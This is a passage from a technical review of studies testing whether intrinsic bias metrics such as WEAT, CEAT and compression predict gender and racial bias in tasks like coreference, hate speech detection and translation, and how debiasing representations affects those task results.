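The researchers tested coreference resolution in English, using WinoBias, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. For the English hate speech test, they labelled thousands of tweets as targeting men, women or neither. The Spanish data covered hatred of women and of migrants. The researchers left out Spanish coreference because the gendered word forms would reveal the answers.

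The English experiments used three standard WEAT tests, which compare how male and female words are associated with career versus family, maths versus art, and science versus art. The Spanish experiments used corrected gender lists and a new test that compares how names associated with migrants and non-migrants relate to pleasant and unpleasant words. With two kinds of embedding and two kinds of gap, this gave 32 combinations. If WEAT reliably predicted bias in tasks, all 32 would show a clear positive correlation.

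Only coreference with word2vec came close, with a moderate and statistically significant correlation for both precision and recall. Coreference with fastText showed no significant correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspected that fastText's use of letter sequences was the reason, because changing one word's vector also affects every other word that shares its letter sequences, which makes the results of debiasing hard to predict.

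In English hate speech detection, the pooled results showed no relationship, but the recall gap followed opposite trends depending on how the embeddings were altered. Higher WEAT scores went with larger gaps among embeddings altered with Attract-Repel, but with smaller gaps among those altered by deleting text. Lowering the WEAT score could therefore have made the detector fairer or less fair. The effect was small either way, as embeddings with very different WEAT scores often had nearly the same recall gap. The precision gap varied more but did not correlate with WEAT.

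Even with unaltered vectors, the direction of the bias also depended on the choice of embedding. With fastText, the detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women. With word2vec, trained on the same kind of tweets, it was 4 points lower for hate aimed at men.

The Spanish results were even less encouraging. Gender showed no positive correlation under any condition and a moderate negative one for precision with fastText. For migrants, the only positive correlation was for recall, with fastText embeddings altered by deleting text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think this one is probably noise, since they had fewer data points for Spanish. The detector also recognised hatred of women more easily than other hatred, so it had no gender gap against women. Its F1 was much lower for hatred of migrants, in the low 60s compared with the high 80s.

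Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. The finding is still influential, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* cites it in 2026. They also argued that if the metrics don't correlate for simple embeddings, adding layers is unlikely to help. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiments didn't test it.

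### Taking the words from the task

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought WEAT and WinoBias were as well matched as possible because both deal with careers. But WEAT's career list consists mostly of words like "salary", "office" and "corporation", while WinoBias is about farmers, editors and secretaries. The other two tests match WinoBias even less closely. For example, an embedding could place "algebra" close to male words and still treat "nurse" neutrally.

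In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with the same kinds of coreference system and hate speech detector. For each setting, they produced 45 embeddings: the original, 20 with different amounts of text deleted, and 24 from different configurations of Attract-Repel. They ran WEAT with the standard word lists and with words taken from the task.

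For coreference, the words were the jobs in WinoBias and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used pointwise mutual information to find words that were unusually common in one type of tweet. This measure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a word's frequency in that type of tweet to its frequency in all tweets. A word that makes up 0.4% of the words in hateful tweets but 0.1% of the words in all tweets scores log₂ 4, or 2. They then picked suitable words by hand from the highest-scoring ones, such as "idiot" and "stupid" for hateful tweets and "thanks" and "liked" for the rest.

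They also measured a racial gap by comparing the detector's performance on white-sounding and African-American-sounding test tweets, which a program had sorted by estimated dialect. The table gives the range of the rank correlations for precision, recall and F1.

| Task | Embedding | Standard WEAT lists | Words from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, meaning settles the answer | word2vec | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.84 |
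| Coreference, meaning settles the answer | fastText | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.91 |
| Coreference, grammar settles the answer | word2vec | −0.16 to −0.09 | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Coreference, grammar settles the answer | fastText | −0.22 to −0.17 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, gender | fastText | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech, race | word2vec | −0.07 to 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.24 |
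| Hate speech, race | fastText | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

The change for coreference is dramatic. FastText did as well as word2vec, so its letter sequences are probably not what spoiled the earlier results.

However, Katô and Miyao changed the words used to alter the embeddings along with the words used to score them. They used the task's words for both steps in the last column and the WEAT lists for both in the standard column, so the two columns describe different sets of embeddings. In the standard column, the job titles may hardly have moved, in which case the coreference gap would hardly have changed and no metric could have predicted it. Scoring the same 45 embeddings with both sets of words would separate the effect of the scoring words from the effect of the words used to alter the embeddings.

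This might also explain why Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a moderate correlation for word2vec with the standard lists, while Katô and Miyao found almost none. Both studies added similar words to the lists before altering the embeddings, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues drew on 100 neighbours and Katô and Miyao on only 10. The longer lists probably included more job titles, as the "housekeeper" and "analyst" examples suggest, so the alterations would have affected coreference more.

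The high correlations show that moving job titles closer to "he" or "she" changes the WEAT score and the coreference gap together, which confirms that the word vectors influence the system's errors. But WEAT scores may not reveal which of two embeddings from different developers is fairer, because those embeddings would differ in many other ways.

Even when the two scores correlate well, a system can score zero on the intrinsic metric and still show bias on the task. When WEAT was zero, the coreference system still had an F1 gap of about 10 points. Some of this gap probably comes from OntoNotes, the male-dominated text from which the system learned to resolve pronouns. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT, since developers could then underestimate the bias.

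They also tried a second intrinsic metric, the Relative Negative Sentiment Bias. Their version for coreference trains a small classifier to tell male words from female ones, applies it to the job titles, and compares the average result for stereotypically male and female jobs. When the metric used words from the task, its correlations with the coreference gaps were between 0.56 and 0.67. Many researchers would call those correlations respectable, but embeddings with nearly the same score had very different gaps, so the metric was little use for judging an individual embedding.

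### Why matching words helped less with hate speech

Katô and Miyao predicted which correlations they would find for hate speech. If an embedding places words typical of African American English closer to hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets in that dialect. It will catch more of the hateful ones, which raises recall, but also flag more harmless ones, which lowers precision, so F1 may barely change. Each gap is the white-sounding score minus the African-American-sounding score, so WEAT should correlate positively with the precision gap and negatively with the recall gap. They expected the reverse for gender because their test paired the male words with the hateful ones.

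They concluded that the results didn't match these expectations well because the correlations were so small. But with words from the task, all eight correlations between WEAT and a precision or recall gap have the predicted sign, although only one is statistically significant (0.33, for gender and recall with word2vec). The eight results aren't independent, since precision tends to fall when recall rises, but they look more like a weak link than no link. It isn't clear that using words from the task explains the link, because the standard lists gave the same signs and slightly larger correlations for gender with fastText.

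This also shows the danger of correlating an intrinsic score with F1 alone, since two changes that both matter to users can cancel out.

Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in how much they depend on single words. A hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so a detector has to use the rest of the tweet. In WinoBias, a model picks which of two jobs a pronoun refers to. This is close to what WEAT measures when it compares the same jobs with the same pronouns. The explanation is plausible, but it also means the best correlation comes from a task that closely resembles the metric.

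### Nineteen ready-made models

Cao and colleagues compared 19 popular pre-trained models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, using each model as its developers had released it. They scored the models on three intrinsic metrics: CEAT, the log probability score of Kurita and colleagues, and StereoSet.

For the task-based scores, they fine-tuned each model on two datasets of toxic comments and hate speech, and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned a particular group. They also had the models continue BOLD prompts and graded the text for toxicity, sentiment, regard and stereotypes. They left out seven models that were unsuited to writing text (all four ALBERT models, both XLNet models and DistilRoBERTa), so the correlations with generated text cover only 12 models.

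Cao and colleagues gave each model a single score per metric, the variance across groups. If a model wrongly flags 4% of harmless comments about Christians, 6% of those about Jews and 8% of those about Muslims, the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67. Swapping the figures for Christians and Muslims gives the same score. Two metrics could therefore correlate perfectly even if one showed the most bias against Muslims and the other against Christians. Variance also exaggerates differences between models. With two groups, it equals a quarter of the squared gap between them, so a model with twice the gap scores four times as high and can dominate the correlation.

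The correlations of CEAT and the log probability score with toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and only 11 of the 24 were positive. The highest, 0.73, was for race, between the log probability score and false alarms in hate speech detection. For religion, the correlation between the same two metrics was −0.38. A correlation needs to be at least about 0.46 with 19 models, or about 0.58 with 12, to be significant at the 5% level, so most of these figures are compatible with no relationship.

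StereoSet did no better, with five correlations with the regard and stereotype scores of the generated text that ranged from −0.32 to 0.10, none of them significant. Sivakumar and colleagues object that this comparison mixes two methods, since StereoSet compares the probabilities of two sentences, while a trained classifier assigns the generated text its stereotype score. That classifier was also trained partly on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so it may reproduce some of their errors about what counts as a stereotype.

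The two datasets also divided people into different groups. For race, StereoSet's variance covered more than 30 labels, including both "Ethiopia" and "Ethiopian", while BOLD had four groups. When Cao and colleagues kept only the four shared groups, using "Japanese" for Asian and "Britain" for white people, the correlation with regard rose from −0.08 to 0.19 and the correlation with stereotypes rose from −0.18 to 0.08. When they instead used StereoSet's sentences as prompts, the correlation with stereotypes rose to 0.02. All three correlations rose, as hoped, but they were still indistinguishable from zero.

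Changing the words had a larger effect. The original CEAT compares how strongly groups are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, which suits a test of sentiment better than one of toxicity. Cao and colleagues replaced these with 20 toxic words, such as "stupid", "racist" and "garbage", and 20 words typical of non-toxic comments, such as "thank" and "friend". The table shows each correlation before and after this change.

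| Task-based score | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, toxic comments (19 models) | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| False alarms, hate speech (19 models) | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text (12 models) | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text (12 models) | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

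The rise from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender is the most striking result in the study. Even with only 12 models, a correlation that high is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval about 0.70 to 0.97). But it is the best of a dozen results, and the same change did not improve the correlation for race. The sentiment correlation for race fell, which makes sense because the new words no longer measure sentiment.

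The first row is more puzzling. Cao and colleagues took the new words from the same dataset of toxic comments they had used to fine-tune and test the models. If matching words were enough, this correlation should have risen the most, but for gender it only reached 0.04. Katô and Miyao also took words from the task, and their hate speech results showed a similarly weak link with errors in classifying comments.

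The prompts also affected the correlation. When Cao and colleagues removed BOLD's faulty religion prompts, the correlation between the original CEAT and sentiment went from −0.42 to 0.11, although the models and the intrinsic metric stayed the same.

Katô and Miyao also object that none of the study's 19 models had been debiased. If the models were all about equally biased, even two good metrics might correlate only weakly, because there would be little difference in bias to measure.

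### The same metric on other sentences

Delobelle and colleagues tested how much an intrinsic score for a contextual model depends on the choice of sentence template. They put 20 random sets of stereotypically male and female jobs into different templates, most of them supposedly neutral, and measured the bias of each set in a single BERT model. If the templates measured the same thing, a set of jobs that looked strongly biased in one should also look that way in another.

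Scores from different templates often disagreed when Delobelle and colleagues used the vector of BERT's start marker, as the original sentence version of WEAT does. Some templates had negatively correlated scores. In the first version of their paper, they reported a correlation slightly below zero between "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", although the two templates contain the same words. Templates agreed much better when they used the vector of the job or gender word itself. "This is the ..." and "That is the ..." then had a correlation of 0.97.

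A metric that depends so heavily on trivial wording can't have a stable correlation with anything else. Researchers could find a link with a task or find none, depending on which template they chose.

Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models (two sizes of BERT, a multilingual BERT, the smaller DistilBERT, and RoBERTa) to predict occupations from biographies and to resolve pronouns. They compared the models' bias on these tasks with their scores on five intrinsic metrics, and saw "no tangible evidence" that the two were related. However, one version of WEAT, which uses the vector of the word itself, correlated strongly with bias in occupation prediction, so they recommend it.

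This recommendation has two problems. First, with five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so even a correlation that looks strong could easily be due to chance. Second, most of the correlations with occupation prediction were negative. Delobelle and colleagues say they expected this because a higher score on that task means more bias. But a higher WEAT score normally means more bias too, so a negative correlation would suggest that the two measures disagree. Their explanation works only if higher intrinsic scores meant less bias.

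*Choose Your Lenses* contains a cleaner test, because it changes the sentences while keeping the models and the metric the same. It builds on work by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, who fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies. They trained some models on the original biographies, some on sets with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and some on biographies without explicit gender words such as "he" and "she".

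Their intrinsic metric was compression, which measures how easily a second program can learn to read a person's gender from the model's embeddings. The more easily it learns, the more compactly it can encode the genders, and the higher the score. When the researchers measured compression on the biographies, it had a strong correlation with several of the gaps in occupation prediction. For one fairness measure, r² was 0.567. (This is the square of the correlation coefficient, so the correlation itself was about 0.75.)

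*Choose Your Lenses* repeated the comparison but measured compression on WinoBias sentences, and r² fell to 0.025. It fell for all nine fairness measures, from a range of 0.046 to 0.567 on the biographies to no more than 0.030 on WinoBias.

These models were trained to classify biographies, so how they represent gender in a short invented sentence about a farmer and an editor may have little to do with how they represent it in a biography. The result is evidence against the idea that each model has a single amount of gender bias that any reasonable set of sentences would reveal. It also makes the original correlation less useful, because a developer who needs the task's own text to compute the intrinsic score could often test the system on the task directly.

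Hosseinpour's 2026 master's thesis, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, compared seven BERT-like models before and after fine-tuning them to detect toxic comments. All seven wrongly flagged harmless comments more often when the comments mentioned men than when they mentioned women. The models ranked similarly on the size of this gap and on the CEAT test for career and family words, but Hosseinpour reports this link for CEAT scores measured after fine-tuning, which is too late to help a developer choose a pre-trained model.

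### What a correlation across models can show

A correlation means something different in studies of altered embeddings than in studies of ready-made models. Altered versions of one embedding differ only in what the researchers changed, so a correlation shows whether the intrinsic score tracks a deliberate change in bias. Ready-made models differ in size, training text and design all at once. A correlation across them would help someone choose a model, whatever its cause, but it might not hold for the next model released.

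A correlation between intrinsic and task scores across occupations within a model does not imply a correlation across models. Suppose that model A gives three jobs intrinsic scores of 1, 2 and 3, and its performance gaps for them are 10, 20 and 30 points. Model B has scores of 2, 3 and 4 and gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points. Within each model, jobs with higher scores have larger gaps. But model B has the higher average score (3 against 2) and the smaller average gap (10 points against 20), so choosing the model with the lower intrinsic score would mean choosing the one with the larger average gap.

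Recent papers sometimes use correlations within a single model as evidence for a new metric. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) proposes a bias score computed from a model's internal representations and reports correlations with the sentence version of WEAT of 0.79 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.73 for Gemma 2 9B. These correlations are across occupations, and include only those for which the older test had found a significant bias. They suggest that the two metrics single out similar occupations, but they can't show whether either metric would rank a set of models correctly.

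The models in the cross-model studies are small and old by today's standards. The largest of the 19 that Cao and colleagues tested had 2.7 billion weights, and none was a chat assistant. One reason is the computing time needed for training. Katô and Miyao's 216 coreference systems took about 270 hours to train on a graphics processor, even though each had fewer than 2 million trainable weights on top of its word vectors. Producing 45 versions of a modern language model, each with a different degree of bias, would take far longer.

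Katô and Miyao accept that their results don't carry over directly to large language models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) says the same of early research in general, because resolving pronouns and detecting toxic comments have little in common with the decisions people now ask language models to make. The paper describes later evidence as mixed, with weak correlations after fine-tuning and stronger ones when researchers prompt a model or have it summarise text.

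## What debiasing a model's representations does to its task results

Experiments that change a model's representations can test whether those representations contribute to performance gaps, which correlations alone can't establish. For example, the link that Steed and colleagues found between word-probability bias and performance gaps could have come from either the pre-training text or the fine-tuning data. If researchers remove gender information from the pre-trained model and keep the fine-tuning data the same, they can attribute a smaller gap to the removal. An unchanged gap is harder to interpret, because it may have come from somewhere else, or the debiasing may have lowered the bias score without removing the information.

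Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that debiasing can lower a bias score and still leave most of the gender information in place. They tested Hard-Debiasing, a method Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016. It scores a word's bias by its position along a gender direction, roughly the line from "she" to "he", and sets that position to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. Here is an invented embedding with two numbers per word, where the first is the position along the gender direction and the second reflects whether the job deals with people or machines.

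| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−0.3, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Receptionist | (−0.2, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| Engineer | (0.3, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
| Mechanic | (0.2, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

After debiasing, the vector for "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", so its bias score is zero. But it is still near "receptionist" and far from "mechanic". A program given the original gender associations of a few jobs could predict those of the rest from how close they are to other jobs.

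Much the same happens in real embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg clustered the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups, using only their vectors. The groups matched the words' original leaning 99.9% of the time before Hard-Debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 such words and tested it on 4,000 others. Hard-Debiasing lowered its accuracy from 98.25% to 88.88%, still far above the 50% expected by chance. Another method, GN-GloVe, trains a new embedding that concentrates gender in one coordinate, which users can drop. The classifier was 96.53% accurate on those vectors and 98.65% accurate on ordinary ones.

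Some of this clustering reflects ordinary meaning. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training camp", and any useful embedding would keep these two sets of words apart. The results for occupations are more worrying, because the correlation between a job's original bias and the number of male-leaning words among its neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 after debiasing. A CV-screening program could still learn from past decisions to prefer one group of jobs and hobbies over the other, even if no word in the CV were closer to "he" than to "she".

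WEAT also detected bias in the debiased vectors when Gonen and Goldberg ran its three gender tests with names such as "Amy" and "John" instead of words such as "girl" and "brother", which Hard-Debiasing handles well. All three results were still significant at the 5% level, although the science test barely met that threshold.

### Three ways to remove gender from a vector

Hard-Debiasing works in three steps:

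1. Subtract the vectors in ten pairs such as "woman" and "man", and use principal component analysis to find the direction g that best summarises the differences.
2. For every neutral word w, subtract the part that lies along g: w′ = w − (w · g)g, where g has length 1.
3. Adjust pairs such as "grandma" and "grandpa" so that each neutral word is equally close to both.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns the gender direction instead of deriving it from a fixed list of pairs. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier used, and trains another classifier on what is left. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than chance. Applied to the last column of the table above, INLP would remove the second number too, because it still separates the jobs, and "nurse" and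 "engineer" would end up with identical vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so much more survives, but each round can remove some useful meaning along with gender.

Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) in 2023 to avoid this damage. It makes the average vector of the male examples equal to that of the female examples while changing the vectors as little as possible. A linear classifier predicts from a weighted sum of the coordinates, so once the averages are equal, it can't be trained to predict gender better than a constant guess. This guarantee doesn't cover classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, such as the one Gonen and Goldberg used.

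### Editing a translation system

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tested all three methods on OPUS-MT translations from English into German, Hebrew and Russian. The system has an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one piece at a time. This gives three sets of vectors to debias: those for the English words entering the encoder, those for the words the decoder has already written, and those the decoder uses to choose the next word.

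The researchers also had to decide which vectors to change in each set. Translation systems split rarer words into several tokens, so "nurse" may have its own vector while a longer job title is spread over several. Debiasing every token garbled the translations. Debiasing only job titles worked better, and debiasing only single-token titles worked best. The table shows the share of WinoMT's 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences that were translated with the right gender.

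| Target language | Before | Best setting | Change in points | Job titles that are one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 57.7% | 61.9% | +4.2 | 83% |
| Hebrew | 45.6% | 48.4% | +2.8 | 65% |
| Russian | 41.0% | 41.2% | +0.2 | 59% |

These gains are small, and they probably overstate what a developer could expect, because each is the best result from several combinations of debiasing method and location. A system that always used masculine forms would get about half of these sentences right, more than the debiased system did in Hebrew or Russian. The paper suggests that Russian gained least because its richer grammar leaves fewer job titles as single tokens. That may be part of the reason, but Hebrew had only slightly more single-token job titles and gained much more.

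Where debiasing was applied mattered as much as the method. Averaged over the three languages, Hard-Debiasing raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.6% when applied to the encoder's input but did not help in the decoder. INLP and LEACE lowered accuracy to about 43% at the encoder's input but raised it in the decoder, to 50.7% and 53.8% at the output. The last two figures are doubtful because the best results for each language average only 50.5%, and no single method should have a higher average on the same sentences.

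The paper's explanation is that INLP and LEACE work best after the decoder's nonlinear layers because they are linear, whereas Hard-Debiasing is nonlinear. This is unconvincing, because Hard-Debiasing uses principal component analysis and subtracts a projection, which are both linear operations. A simpler possibility is that gender information has different uses in different places. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", removing a male association from "doctor" takes away a misleading clue, but it doesn't help the system work out that "her" refers to the doctor. The paper notes that translation systems also need better coreference resolution.

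Testing only anti-stereotypical sentences can also miss errors that debiasing introduces. Suppose debiasing removes the female association from "nurse" and the system defaults to the masculine. It will then get the gender of more male nurses right, which raises the score on anti-stereotypical sentences, but it will also render more female nurses as male. Only pro-stereotypical sentences would reveal those errors.

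A manual check of one Hard-Debiasing setting confirmed that some corrections were real. Debiasing changed only 184 of the 1,584 translations, and 32% of those, or about 59, now had the correct gender for the occupation. The automatic score had suggested a somewhat lower share, 26%.

Hard-Debiasing and LEACE lowered BLEU, the word-overlap measure of translation quality, only slightly, while INLP lowered it more. The test texts were news and TED talks, in which the edited job titles are probably rare, so BLEU could miss damage to sentences that contain them. Tests of other tasks have the same problem. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) compared five techniques and found that they tended to make models worse at predicting text but had little effect on how well they did language-understanding tasks. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language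 Models* (2023) looked at benchmark items containing female, male or stereotypical words, which debiasing should affect most. It concluded that ordinary benchmarks had underestimated the effect on every task it tested.

An earlier English–Spanish experiment looked more encouraging. In *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) trained translation systems that started from ordinary GloVe, Hard-Debiased GloVe or GN-GloVe vectors. They tested sentences such as "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk", in which "friend" should become *amiga*. Some versions replaced "her" with a name such as "Mary". The table gives the percentage of translations that used *amiga*, first for "her" and then for "Mary".

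| Starting vectors | In the encoder | In the decoder | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GloVe | 2.6 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 4.0 | 100.0 / 90.0 |
| Hard-Debiased GloVe | 100.0 / 99.5 | 12.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 100.0 / 7.7 | 97.2 / 51.8 | 99.6 / 56.4 |

A system without pretrained word vectors scored 99.8% for "her" and 69.5% for "Mary". Escudé Font and Costa-jussà therefore credit Hard-Debiasing in both the encoder and decoder with a gain of 30 points for "Mary", with no loss of BLEU (29.95 against 29.78). But Hard-Debiasing in the decoder alone cut the score for "her" to 12%, and even with ordinary GloVe vectors that score ranged from 2.6% to 100% depending on where they were used. With results varying this much and only one result per setting, it's hard to tell the effect of debiasing from random variation in training.

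The test is also easier than it looks because it scores only the word "friend". Several systems produced *mi amiga trabaja como mecánico de refrigeración*, which counts as correct because *amiga* is feminine, even though the job title *mecánico* is masculine. The vectors also kept changing as the systems learned to translate, so training could have restored some of the gender information that debiasing had removed.

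### What survives fine-tuning

The same risk arises whenever developers fine-tune a debiased language model. Steed and colleagues applied SentDebias, a version of Hard-Debiasing for contextual models, to RoBERTa before fine-tuning it to predict occupations from biographies. They varied the strength of debiasing by scaling the component they subtracted. The standard strength of 1 removes the gender component, while a strength of 50 leaves one 49 times as large in the opposite direction. The word-probability bias fell as intended, but the performance gaps hardly changed. Across occupations, the gaps at a strength of 50 correlated at 0.96 with the gaps without debiasing.

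Even removing pre-training entirely had a similar result. Steed and colleagues trained a version of the model starting from random weights. It was less accurate than the pre-trained model (80.4% compared with 86.3%), but the two models' gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.93. This is strong evidence that the biographies alone could teach the model most of the pattern.

A regression supported the same conclusion. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's recall to men's. Lowering the word-probability bias by as much as debiasing did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio.

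This regression shows only a correlation, and Steed and colleagues could not confirm a causal effect by intervention. When they balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the gaps stayed almost the same. They suggest that the counts are only a proxy for the real source of bias, since balancing them doesn't change how the biographies describe men and women.

Their second task, detecting toxic comments, shows that pre-training still matters. When they deleted every mention of groups such as gay or Jewish people from the fine-tuning data, the pre-trained model's pattern of false alarms had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern, compared with 0.09 for a model without pre-training. The pre-trained model also classed the single word "gay" as toxic. It had evidently learned some of its bias from the pre-training text, and cleaning the task data did not remove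 it.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested whether the weak effect was limited to one model or method. They debiased seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families in three ways. One method pushed the vectors of gender-neutral words to be at right angles to those of gendered words. The other two trained the models further, either on text with the genders swapped or with more of the network's connections randomly switched off. The tasks included occupation prediction and an inference test in which "The accountant ate a bagel" should neither imply nor contradict "The man ate a bagel".

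Intrinsic scores correlated only weakly with bias on these tasks, and the debiased models relearned social biases during fine-tuning. Kaneko and colleagues attribute the relearning to stereotyped associations in the fine-tuning texts and to the labels people gave those texts, which can also be biased. Debiasing the pre-trained model changes neither the texts nor the labels.

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) checked what gender information remained after debiasing but before fine-tuning. They trained a classifier to tell female words from male ones ("she" from "he", for example), then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". In ALBERT, after SentDebias, it still predicted the stereotypical gender almost as accurately as before, but with much less confidence. The lower confidence offers little protection, because fine-tuning can amplify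 a weak signal. If the remaining gender component is a tenth of its old size, a task classifier can give it ten times the weight.

None of the three debiasing methods that Tokpo and colleagues tried significantly narrowed the recall gap on its own. Changing the fine-tuning data, by deleting gender words or adding copies with the genders swapped, worked much better. Swapping genders in both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data produced the smallest gaps, so debiasing the pre-trained model may help when combined with other methods.

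SentDebias did significantly improve counterfactual fairness, which measures how much a prediction changes when someone swaps the gender words in the input. Tokpo and colleagues point out that SentDebias removes gender from the representation of the whole sentence, which is the task classifier's input. In this setting, it therefore acts partly on the task system itself, not just on the general model's word representations.

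They also object to how Steed and colleagues measured intrinsic bias. SentDebias changes the vectors of "he" and "she" as well as those of the job titles, so the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities may shrink even if the job titles keep their stereotypes. The concern is reasonable, but SentDebias still had the best score when Tokpo and colleagues reversed the test and measured the probability of the stereotyped word given the gender. Their objection also doesn't explain why RoBERTa's performance gaps stayed the same.

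Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) had more success with a different kind of debiasing in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with an added objective that penalised bias, then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without penalising bias. They found the approach promising across hate speech detection, toxicity detection, occupation prediction and coreference, though difficulties remained.

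This result doesn't contradict the other studies. Steed and colleagues erased a direction from the model's vectors, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the model to behave less unfairly on a real task before moving it to another. Steed and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues' work to support their view that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pre-training.

Biases from pre-training can also show up as false statements in generated text. In an experiment by Ladhak and colleagues, summaries gave people the wrong nationality because of their names. Models that rephrased the source more freely showed more of this bias than models that mostly copied it. Changing the fine-tuning method or the training data could reduce these errors, but those that remained still followed the same associations between names and countries. Copying the stated nationality removes the need to guess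 it, which may be why the same bias in a base model can do more harm in one summariser than in another.

### Debiasing the task and looking inside the model

Goldfarb-Tarrant had earlier made word vectors more or less biased and measured the effect on tasks, but nobody knew whether a fairer task system would also have less gender information in its representations. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* by debiasing the fine-tuning data and then checking whether the model's representations had changed.

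They measured this information by compression, the score based on how easily a second program (a probe) learns to read gender from the embeddings. Accuracy alone can mislead, since a probe with enough examples may simply memorise them. The compression score takes into account how many examples it needs:

1. Divide the labelled examples into blocks and charge one bit for each label in the first block, as for a coin toss.
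2. Train the probe on that block and have it predict the next. A correct label that it gave a probability of p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident right answers are cheap and confident wrong ones are expensive.
3. Add that block to the training data and repeat until no blocks are left.
4. Divide the cost of guessing every label by the total cost.

Suppose there are 1,000 biographies. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode, the next 300 take 0.3 bits each, and the last 600 take 0.1 bits each. The total is 100 + 90 + 60, or 250 bits, so the compression is 1,000/250, or 4. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, the probe would do no better than chance and the compression would be about 1.

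Orgad and colleagues then tested whether the task's bias could come back. They froze the language model, discarded its classification layer, and trained a new layer on the original, biased data. The table shows their results for occupation prediction with RoBERTa. The bias figure is the correlation between an occupation's recall gap and its share of women, so 0 means the gap doesn't tend to rise or fall with the share of women.

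| Fine-tuning data | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gender words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples to balance the genders more than halved the bias, but compression barely fell, and most of the bias returned when the researchers retrained the last layer. The language model still contained the gender information, but the original classification layer had learned not to use it. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues kept RoBERTa frozen, so that it could not change, and trained only a classification layer on the reduced data. The bias figure was just 0.15. A task system can therefore become much fairer while any intrinsic score of its language model stays the same.

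The amount of bias that returned depends on the fairness measure. The same model's sufficiency gap, which reflects whether a predicted occupation is equally reliable for men and women, rose only from 1.22 to 1.32 after retraining. The gap was 9.70 for the model trained on the original data.

The benefit of balancing also seems to conflict with Steed and colleagues' results for the same model and task. One likely reason is that they had removed the pronouns from their biographies. With pronouns present, a model can learn that "she" makes "nurse" more likely, and balancing removes that association. Without pronouns, the model must rely on subtler differences in how people describe men and women, which balancing leaves in place. The two studies also summarised the gaps differently.

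Compression correlated with task bias more strongly than did CEAT, the version of WEAT for contextual models. In coreference, the gap in F1 between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences had an r² of 0.82 with compression and 0.25 with CEAT. After retraining, these values were 0.71 and 0.005. In occupation prediction, the strongest correlations appeared only after retraining. Before retraining, compression's r² with the nine fairness measures ranged from 0.001 to 0.35, and CEAT's never exceeded 0.08.

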